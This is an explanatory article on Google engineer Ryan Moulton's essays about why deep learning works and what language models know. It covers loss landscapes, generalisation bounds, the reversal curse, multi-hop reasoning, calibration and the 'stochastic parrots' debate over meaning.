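# Ryan Moulton on what language models know and on AI risk

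## Who is Ryan Moulton, and how does he explain why deep learning works?

Ryan Moulton is a machine-learning engineer who has worked on Google Search since about 2006. He writes about artificial intelligence on his WordPress blog and, under the name moultano, on Hacker News, X and Bluesky. Most of this writing is short posts, but it includes two long essays. The later one, *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know* (2023), is about what language models know. The earlier one, from 2020, is about why deep learning, the technology underlying those models, works.

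Moulton works on ranking, the part of a search engine that decides which web pages come first. In May 2025 the trade site Search Engine Roundtable described him as a Google Search engineer with more than 18 years on its ranking algorithms. His Hacker News profile, under the username moultano, describes his job as "trying to make your search results not suck". He has written there that he helped launch ranking changes that cost Google substantial revenue, and that he learned of the loss only months later. Search Engine Roundtable covered that comment in *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* (2021). In 2025 he disputed on X a judge's reading of search-quality experiments that he had set up himself.

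A neural network, the subject of the 2020 essay, is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image or a piece of text goes in as a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple operations. Other numbers come out, such as the probability that the image shows a cat. Training sets the parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a collection of examples, and gradient descent lowers that loss in small steps. At each step it computes, for every parameter at once, which way a slight change would reduce the loss, and then moves them all a little that way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the step as

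$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ its slope with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The process has to start somewhere, and it usually starts at random, with each parameter an independent draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero.

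A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs gradient descent over a large amount of text. Developers usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts its parameters according to a score. Both stages make small changes to an enormous number of parameters by following a slope, and Moulton's essay is about why this works.

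### A puzzle about size

Moulton published *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't* on 18 October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion parameters. He tries to explain why models "always get better when they are bigger and deeper", even when they are trained on the same amount of data or less. This looks backwards to anyone who learned statistics on small models. A curve with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through any ten data points, including their noise, and often swings wildly between them. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the textbook remedy is to use fewer parameters. Yet large networks often have more parameters than training examples and still do well on examples that weren't in their training data.

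Sejnowski (2020) raised the same puzzle in a scientific journal that year. He wrote in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that the results should be impossible according to both statistics and the theory of nonconvex optimisation, which deals with surfaces that have more than one valley. According to statistics, models with so many parameters should need far more data. Optimisation theory raises a separate problem: gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it should get stuck in a poor valley long before it finds a good one. Moulton's first two arguments address this second problem.

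Moulton describes himself as "not an expert" and says he is writing down intuitions that specialists share in conversation but leave out of papers because they cannot prove them. He thinks his account is more likely to be incomplete than wrong, and he acknowledges that the effects he describes may not be the main causes. He refers readers who find it too hand-wavy to the research on "lottery tickets", which he considers the closest thing to a formal version.

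### Are good parameters close to random ones?

Moulton's first argument is that a network with sensibly scaled random parameters is already close to a good one. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension, and the more random terms a sum has, the less it varies relative to its mean. So in a space with billions of dimensions, all sets of parameters are about equally far from each other, and the everyday picture of good and bad regions no longer applies.

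A short calculation, which is not in his essay, bears out the statistical part. Take two random vectors with $n$ coordinates, every coordinate an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1. The difference between two matching coordinates has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summed over all coordinates, the squared distance has mean $2n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8n}$, and its relative spread is

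$$\frac{\sqrt{8n}}{2n} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For $n = 2$ that is 100%, so some pairs of points nearly touch and others lie several times further apart than average. For $n = 10{,}000$ it is 1.4%, and for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters it is about 0.0003%.

So no random starting point is noticeably luckier than another, but it doesn't follow that good parameters are *near*. The typical distance in this example is $\sqrt{2n}$, which grows with $n$. For 175 billion coordinates, it is roughly 590,000 times the typical size of a single coordinate. Moulton's remark that one can get anywhere with "a short jump" holds only for each parameter separately. If a network had exactly one good setting, itself a Gaussian draw, every starting point would be equally far from it, as he says, but that wouldn't help anyone find it. Moulton rules this case out by explicitly assuming that good sets of parameters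 are plentiful and come from roughly the same distribution as the starting ones. He calls this assumption "pretty mild", but his explanation depends mostly on it.

Experiments support the claim that good settings are plentiful. *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) builds on a finding about networks that are trained only within a random flat slice of their parameter space, so that gradient descent has, say, a few hundred directions available out of hundreds of thousands. These networks still reach almost the accuracy of unrestricted ones, provided the slice has more than a certain small number of dimensions, which depends on the task. A random straight line through a room will almost surely miss any particular point, but it will hit a wall. Similarly, a slice with few dimensions will reliably meet the good settings only if they extend in nearly all the remaining dimensions. Accuracy also varied surprisingly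 little between random slices, which is about as close as an experiment can come to showing that "there are no bad places to start".

The same paper makes Moulton's condition that the starting magnitudes be "about right" more specific. Networks trained well when they started within a certain range of distances from the origin. This range forms a thick, hollow shell, which gives the paper its title.

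In one idealised case, a good setting really does lie far closer to the start than a second random draw would. This is "lazy" learning, one of the simplifying limits that Simon and colleagues list, in which a network is so wide that each parameter hardly moves before the network fits its data. Such small movements are enough because a vast number of them add up in the output, not because of equal distances. Practical networks often move much further.

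### Does training get stuck?

Moulton's second argument is that high-dimensional spaces are unlikely to contain local optima. A local optimum of a loss is a point from which no small step leads lower. At such a point, he notes, every slope is zero and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives describing the surface's curvature, is positive semidefinite, meaning that the surface doesn't bend downwards in any direction. If the surface bends up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle, and gradient descent can leave it by going down. "In 4 dimensions, you can walk through walls", he writes, and GPT-3 has 175 billion dimensions. He thinks that if the landscape has any randomness, it is vanishingly unlikely that every direction will be uphill at once.

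The arithmetic behind this is the same as for coin tosses. If each of $n$ directions at a flat point has an independent one-half probability of bending up, the probability that they all do is $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 4 for two dimensions and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The LessWrong post *LDL 2* uses the example of 10,000 dimensions, where the probability is about $10^{-3010}$, and sets out to calculate how many flat points a training run would have to meet for a 10% chance that one of them is a true optimum. (Its equation gives the figure for a 90% chance, which is about twenty times larger, a small difference for a number with three thousand digits.) For GPT-3 the probability, written as a decimal, would begin with some 53 billion zeros.

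*LDL 2* acknowledges that this estimate depends on a large assumption. Directions in a network are not independent, because all the parameters feed the same outputs and training has adjusted them jointly from the first step. A plain bowl, the sum of the squares of all the coordinates, is certain to have a minimum in any number of dimensions, because whatever bends one direction upwards bends them all. Upward and downward bends also don't seem equally likely. *The Goldilocks zone* found an unusual excess of upward-bending directions in the shell that contains the best starting points for networks.

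A commenter under *LDL 2* raised a more damaging objection. Gradient descent goes downhill until it can go no further, so if optima exist at all, it is liable to end in one, however rare they are among flat points. For example, a curve with two valleys, one deeper than the other, and a hump between them has three flat points, two of which are minima. If each of 100 parameters has its own copy of the curve and the heights are added up, only about 2 in every $10^{18}$ flat points are minima. But there are still $2^{100}$ minima, only one of which is the deepest, and descent from almost any starting point ends in one of the others. The commenter gave a similar example using cosines, in which the number of poor optima multiplies with each added dimension. Having many dimensions is therefore not enough, and something about the losses of neural networks in particular must be favourable.

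It does seem to be. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) noted that fear of local minima had led researchers to devise elaborate workarounds, while modern networks were reaching negligible training error with plain gradient descent. They measured the loss along a straight line through parameter space from a network's initial random parameters to its trained ones, and found no significant obstacles across a variety of networks. Researchers can draw this line only after training, and gradient descent does not follow it, but the result is hard to reconcile with a loss landscape full of barriers.

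Other research of that period compared networks of different sizes. Small networks had a real chance of ending in a bad minimum, but that chance fell quickly as networks grew. In large networks, most minima gave similar results on test data, and searching for the lowest point was useless in practice and could cause overfitting. Theoretical work on random surfaces supported these findings. On such surfaces, flat points high up are overwhelmingly saddles, and the remaining minima lie near the bottom. This is a weaker claim than Moulton's and better supported, though an engineer would act the same way on either. Moulton says that large models have essentially no optima to get stuck in, whereas the earlier researchers found that such optima exist but that it hardly matters which one training reaches.

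The image of walking through walls leaves out how long it may take to escape a saddle, even when there is a way out. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a downward curvature of 0.001, plain gradient descent near a saddle increases its distance from the flat point by one part in 100,000 per step, so it needs about 69,000 steps to double that distance.

Moulton even doubts that an optimum exists. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks* quotes him as saying that "all real models diverge". LLMs train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In the simplest case, with one parameter $w$ and one example, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. It is 0.31 at $w=1$, 0.007 at $w=5$ and 0.00005 at $w=10$. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so a larger $w$ is always slightly better, and the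 parameter diverges while the loss settles down. Moulton exempts losses that can reach their minimum, such as squared error. He also exempts training with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but says that regularisation hurts performance. That claim is doubtful as a general rule, since OpenAI used a mild form of regularisation to train GPT-3.

### Why a good fit carries over to new data

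If both of Moulton's arguments are right, gradient descent will reliably reach a low loss on its training examples, but that doesn't answer Sejnowski's other complaint. In a well-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted those too, even though there was no pattern to learn. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, credits their paper with posing the question that has since driven the theory of deep learning, which is why networks that could overfit don't. Escape routes for gradient descent can't be the answer, because they are also open when the labels are random. This is a serious gap in the two arguments, since the essay set out to explain why larger models do better on the *same* data.

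Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a different kind of answer. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, which means letting the model represent almost anything but giving it a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of $x$ it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a straight line, because that fits with the smallest penalty. It uses higher powers only when it needs them to fit the data. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every dataset size he tried.

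Wilson backs this with a bound that long predates modern networks. For a network trained on $m$ examples it reads

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}} \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new data, $E_{\text{train}}$ the error on the training data, $\Delta$ the range the error can take, and $K$ the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the network, given its architecture. The inequality fails with probability at most $\delta$. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, but the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper limit. Suppose a network compresses to 20,000 bits and has trained on a million examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most about 8 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a huge network that compresses well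 has a better guarantee than a small one that does not. A network that has memorised random labels compresses badly.

Wilson's paper also qualifies the "always" in Moulton's puzzle. In the pattern called double descent, error on new data first falls as a model grows, then rises around the size where the model can just barely fit its training examples, and then falls again, so a bigger model is reliably better only past that peak. Wilson reproduces this in a simple linear model and a neural network.

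The bound explains why a compressible network does well on new data, but not why gradient descent ends at a compressible network when so many settings fit equally well. Wilson suggests that size is itself a source of the soft preference for simplicity. The lottery-ticket research that Moulton recommends gives a different reason why size helps: a large random network contains many smaller networks, a few of which happen to start out well placed to learn the task, and a larger network contains more of those few. Neither idea is the accepted explanation. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic that a theory is coming, wrote in April 2026 that the field still has no unified scientific framework for why neural networks learn as well as they do.

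## What does it mean for a language model to know something?

An LLM is trained on far more text than a person could read, yet it can miss connections that any reader would make. Moulton's 2023 essay, *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know*, is about how both can be true. He wrote it because he had been arguing about LLMs for years and kept rebuilding the same case. In a summary posted on the discussion forum The Motte as moultano, he wrote that the maximalist and minimalist claims about what LLMs can do are "simultaneously true, and not in conflict with one another".

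### Coverage and integration

According to the summary, a mind made out of text can vary in coverage, which is how much text it has absorbed, and in integration, which is how far it has unified that text into a coherent model. Moulton places a search engine at one extreme, with high coverage and low integration, because it holds an enormous number of pages, each more or less unchanged. An individual person is at the other extreme, with low coverage and high integration. LLMs are somewhere between the two.

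The summary doesn't list the claims he wants to reconcile, but the axes suggest how he might do it. People who are amazed that one program can discuss both Hittite grammar and tax law are noticing coverage that no human has, while those who call it a "stochastic parrot", a recombiner of word patterns, may be noticing lapses in integration, such as two answers that contradict each other. Both observations can be accurate, but it would be a mistake to judge the whole system by either one.

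Moulton says his most important point is that every position on this range is useful for some kind of task. Even low integration has advantages. (The examples here are not his.) If two web pages disagree, a search engine keeps both, along with their authors' names, and the reader can judge between them. A mind that has merged them into one belief has lost the disagreement and probably the names too. That loss matters to someone checking the exact wording of a statute. A surgeon deciding whether to operate, by contrast, needs a small body of well-integrated knowledge. An LLM suits work that needs passable connections across a very wide range of subjects, such as explaining an obscure program's error message to a beginner in Portuguese.

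The difference is easiest to see when no single document contains the answer. In another invented example that isn't Moulton's, an inspection report records that the bolts in a footbridge came from a factory's March batch. The factory recalls that batch in a notice that doesn't mention any bridge. Is the footbridge safe?

- A search for the footbridge finds the report. It doesn't find the recall, unless the user thinks of running a second search for the bolts.
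- An inspector who has read the report will probably think of the footbridge as soon as she reads the recall, before anyone asks. But she has read the reports for only a few dozen bridges.
- An LLM may have had both documents in its training text, along with those for thousands of other bridges. If someone asks, it may put them together, or it may recite each one correctly and still miss the connection.

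Making every such connection in advance would take a lot of computation. A collection of $n$ documents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 documents and about 500 billion for a million. At one second per pair, the million documents would take nearly 16,000 years. Some answers need three documents, and 1,000 documents already contain more than 166 million triples.

This is how much work the crudest method takes, though. The inspector doesn't compare the recall with everything she has ever read. She already thinks of the footbridge as part of the March batch, so the recall immediately reminds her of it. A coherent model makes most of the comparisons unnecessary, but building one is hard.

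### Facts that models store but fail to connect

A few months after the essay, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, documented a simple failure of integration. They invented celebrities and wrote one-sentence facts about them, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They paraphrased each fact 30 times, keeping the name and the description in the same order, and trained GPT-3 further on the results. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time. In the reverse direction, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. The model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

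They found a similar gap with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

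The models could reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored it, not the logic. Training on more text is a poor remedy. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order in the entire training text.

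They got much better results by training on every passage twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) similarly reports that once a model has seen facts in both orders, its accuracy is nearly identical in both directions. But when Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal states of models trained with related remedies, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, they found little sign that the models had unified each fact. The evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction.

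That result complicates any attempt to measure Moulton's axes. In his terms, the remedy adds coverage, which produces the same answers that integration would have. Similarly, if a local newspaper has already reported that the footbridge contains recalled bolts, a model can repeat the conclusion without connecting any facts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing both facts. They taught models, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training covered 693 such pairs. It also included the combined question for 450 of them, to show the models what to do, and the test used the other 243. The models, which included GPT-4o, could recall the individual facts, and they did well on the combined question if they could write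 out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance.

The same models did combine facts that had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when only one of the facts was new. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. So the failure depends partly on how the model learned a fact. A fact learned from a few dozen paraphrases late in training seems to be more isolated than one learned in pretraining, and Balesni and colleagues warn against reading too much into artificial set-ups.

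### Why a stored fact can be out of reach

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch on invented facts. It had eight layers, which process a question in order. To answer where Russ's spouse was born without writing anything down, such a network must first identify the spouse, Hay, in its lower layers, and then look up Hay's birthplace, Showing, in its upper ones. But when it trains on the plain fact that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers learn only to pass the result along. So when the network gets the combined question, it identifies Hay only after passing the layers that can look up Hay's birthplace.

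The pattern of successes fits this account. The network learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had served as the second step of another combined question in training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, it stayed near chance no matter how long it trained. The account also suggests that writing out the intermediate step helps because the written word "Hay" goes back in at the bottom, where the layers can look it up. Zhang and colleagues achieved a similar benefit without writing by making the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the network in effect ran the same layers twice. It could then combine the facts that the ordinary version could not.

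The looped network didn't need a training example for each pair of facts, which changes what the pair count means. A change in design let it combine facts it had already stored, and the work this takes has little to do with 500 billion comparisons.

### Must coverage and integration trade off?

Moulton names two axes, integration and coverage, but then describes a single "spectrum". His three cases do fit on one line, with integration rising as coverage falls, but other combinations are conceivable. A tourist's phrasebook is low on both. A mind that had absorbed the whole web and made it cohere would be high on both, but his summary doesn't mention this possibility. If nothing can be high on both, LLMs can become more coherent only by becoming narrower.

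The definitions don't require this, and the experiments are evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues' network memorised its training examples long before it could answer new combined questions. It gained that ability only after further training on the same examples, so its integration increased while its coverage stayed the same.

The same seems to have happened among commercial models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) He combined unrelated facts so that the combined answer was unlikely to have been published, and the models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from the year of Moulton's essay, got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got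 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop the model from reasoning in writing first. Still, there is no sign that the newer models improved by covering less.

Part of the gain came from having the models process the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds no information but gives the network more room to compute. When Greenblatt did this, Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The stored facts were the same in both conditions, so some of what looks like integration happens when the question arrives. Moulton's definition, which is about text that a mind has already unified, doesn't obviously cover this. An LLM with a search tool is the most extreme case. With a search engine's coverage,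 it can fetch the inspection report and the recall notice and combine them on the spot, without having integrated either document beforehand.

Even so, models do not automatically integrate what they know. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. The large ones scored roughly 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. He then gave them a small puzzle with all the facts in the prompt. It listed three people's birth years, made three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question about the result. Guessing gives 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of irrelevant text. These were small models straight out of pretraining, well below the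 commercial state of the art, but they show that a model can score well on a test of knowledge and still be poor at connecting two sentences. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining.

There may still be a trade-off when computing time is fixed, since more time on old text leaves less for new text. Moulton's line would then be a fair description only of what was practical in 2023. His two axes hold up better than his single range. Also, in all these experiments the model is prompted for the connection. The inspector who thinks of the footbridge while reading about bolts is doing something harder, because he makes the connection without a prompt, and a model could score 100% on Greenblatt's questions without ever doing that.

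### Knowing what one knows

A reader of moultano's post on The Motte proposed a further axis, reflectivity, which is how far a system integrates knowledge of its own operation. The reader noted that even a search engine has a little reflectivity if it can display a notice that it is down. LLMs might make things up because they lack it. The reader wrote that they may be confident or uncertain, "but they cannot condition on their confidence".

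One could answer that this is only integration applied to the system itself. But pretraining text also has a gap: it describes the world and other people's opinions of it, and can't describe what this particular model will turn out to know. Even if the model integrated that text perfectly, it still wouldn't know its own limits.

Another commenter replied that the problem comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The commenter said that before this stage, GPT-4's answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards, its answers would sound certain when they were right only 70% of the time, and it would respond that it couldn't answer when it had a 30% chance of being right. The commenter had heard that this happened because raters prefer a confident error to a hedge.

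OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report supports the direction of this claim but not its details. It measures calibration on part of MMLU with the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the total, $\text{acc}_b$ the fraction of the group that is right, and $\text{conf}_b$ its average confidence. The error rose from 0.007 before the later training to 0.074 after it, or from under one percentage point to about seven. However, the test measured "confidence" as the probability that the network assigned to an answer letter, and didn't ask GPT-4 how sure it was. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still be unable to report them or act on them, which was the first reader's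 complaint. Calibration also doesn't require knowledge, since a program that picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The thread then turned to whether anyone could train a model to recognise its own uncertainty. One participant doubted it, because whether a model is sure depends on its state of knowledge at the time, and no training set represents that. This is a good objection to training on fixed text. It has much less force against reinforcement learning, which scores the model's *own* answers, so that the model's state of knowledge enters through its successes and failures. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering only if

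$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with $k=0$ it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most benchmarks in effect set $k$ to zero, and that this is one reason models keep stating guesses as fact.

There is also evidence that models already have internal signals that such training could use. A commenter in the thread cited an experiment on LLaMA 7B, an early open model, in which a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity identified true answers more accurately than the model's own output did, with a difference of 40%. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features that switch this circuit off when the question names somebody familiar. By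 activating those features artificially, they could make the model invent facts about an unfamiliar person. The same error can occur without interference when the model recognises a name but has little else stored about the person, because a familiar name is enough to switch off the refusal.

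## Do language models understand what they write?

A model can store facts, combine them and track its own confidence, but it is still an open question whether words mean anything to it. Some linguists and philosophers argue that words can't mean anything to a model. Moulton argued against this view in short posts on Bluesky in 2026. His arguments work better against some versions of the view than others.

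### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, begin with definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers want to communicate. They write it as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. By "language model" they mean a system that trains only on predicting strings, so it sees expressions and never intents. They conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

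In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting the replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the two. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut is, can only send something that followed similar messages before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

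The islander might well accept the reply about the catapult, because she supplies the meaning herself. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies this to all generated text. It argues that readers automatically build a picture of a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer, so the coherence they find is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a language model stitches together forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender still holds this view. In a June 2026 interview, summarised in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase described text-generating LLMs and was not an insult or a label for all AI.

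*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues on more philosophical grounds that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that LLMs have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about it, but what she said still seems false, so her intention must have fixed which kind of bat she meant. When an LLM produces the same sentence, nothing fixes which kind it means. The intention can be implicit, which requires only that the speaker's internal representation of a thought explain her words.

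One reply is that LLMs borrow their meanings from the people whose text they learned from. Someone who knows the mathematician Peano only as a name on a web page can still refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye follow the philosopher Saul Kripke in answering that the borrower must also intend to use the name for the same person as those they got it from. A person who hears the name Napoleon and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

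### Code that runs with nobody reading it

Moulton thinks that mathematics and code refute the claim that generated text has meaning only through a human reader. Code acts whether or not anyone reads it. His argument can be set out in four steps, though the layout is not his:

1. If generated text has meaning only through a human reader, then text that no human reads has no meaning.
2. LLMs write programs that computers run, and proofs that computers check, without any human reading them.
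3. What happens when a computer runs or checks them depends on what they mean.
4. So they have meaning without a human reader, and the claim is false.

The third step is the weak point. Something can cause an effect without meaning anything. A key opens a lock, and a punched card makes a loom weave a rose, but neither is a statement. A sceptic can add that people decided what each command in the programming language does, so any meaning in the code comes from them.

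But this second reply is a large concession, because if the designers of a language fixed the meaning of its programs in advance, that meaning doesn't depend on a reader. Bender and Koller themselves define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. By that definition, a program has a meaning no matter who wrote it. So for code, Moulton is right that meaning doesn't depend on the reader.

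A model that writes valid code doesn't necessarily understand it. A monkey could, with great luck, type a valid program. Bender and Koller suggested a better test, which is whether the system can work out a given program's output. Their point was that this would be an absurd thing to ask of a model that had seen only code, without inputs or outputs. But they conceded that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

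That concession matters more than it did in 2020. Developers now use reinforcement learning on programming tasks and score the model's code by running it, so such a model is no longer a "language model" in Bender and Koller's strict sense. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges complains that people still use Bender and Koller's argument against models that meet the pair's own criteria for grounding, the connection between words and the world. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the parrot critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. An addition to the post reports that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, does not count "AI systems" as stochastic parrots.

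However, unit tests can't teach a model what a coconut is. Even in programming, they leave out the user's intent, which is part of what Bender and Koller mean by understanding. Suppose a user asks for the second-largest number in a list, and an LLM writes the Python expression `sorted(xs)[-2]`. Python's rules determine that this gives 4 for the list 3, 9, 4 and 9 for the list 9, 9, 4, but they don't determine whether the user wanted 9 or 4 for the second list.

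### What would count as intelligence?

Moulton also asks what would count as intelligence if writing a long proof of an open result and finding thousands of software vulnerabilities do not. Several AI proofs from 2026 fit the first example. The second probably refers to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

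The most famous of them settles the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line per second nonstop would need 197 days to finish it. The proof therefore also supports Moulton's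 argument about readers, although somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem to check that it matches Riemann's conjecture.

In both of his examples, success doesn't depend on a generous reader. The islander can read sense into an empty compliment about her catapult, but a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a supposed vulnerability is real only if an attacker can use it to get in.

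In practice, a program couldn't get the same results by trying things blindly until the checker accepted one. If each step of a proof offered only ten choices, there would be $10^{100}$ candidate proofs of 100 steps. The model must be choosing well, and having a checker doesn't explain how it does so.

A better reply is that Moulton has changed the subject from meaning to intelligence. Chess programs beat every human champion, but hardly anyone concludes from this that they know what a bishop is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from an LLM's output, so no proof, however impressive, would count against their thesis.

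Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they described tests. Their argument gave people a reason to expect particular failures, but it has turned out to be a poor guide to what LLMs can do, even allowing for the extra training that newer models get. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is compatible with any level of performance, so an LLM's success can't refute it, but it also can't be used to predict what an LLM will fail at.

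In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) rejects claims of this kind because no observation could refute them. He argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", and that people should stop talking about "fake understanding" until they can tell it from the real thing. He told LaMDA, a Google chatbot, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". Asked what broke, LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball instead, LaMDA said the violin broke. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the answer depends on knowing which things are fragile.

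He also compares LLMs with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote vividly about colours she knew only through language and association. Bender and Katz (2026) object that this dehumanises Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. The comparison is also weak evidence, because Keller could touch and smell things and had people around her, so she had a great deal to connect her words to. Her case shows that someone can use *some* words well without perceiving what they refer to, but not that a system could learn all words that way.

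### Do models only interpolate?

Another way to play down LLMs is to say that they only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have already seen. A common rebuttal cites Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They use a strict definition, by which a new point $x$ is an interpolation only if it is a weighted average of the training points $x_i$:

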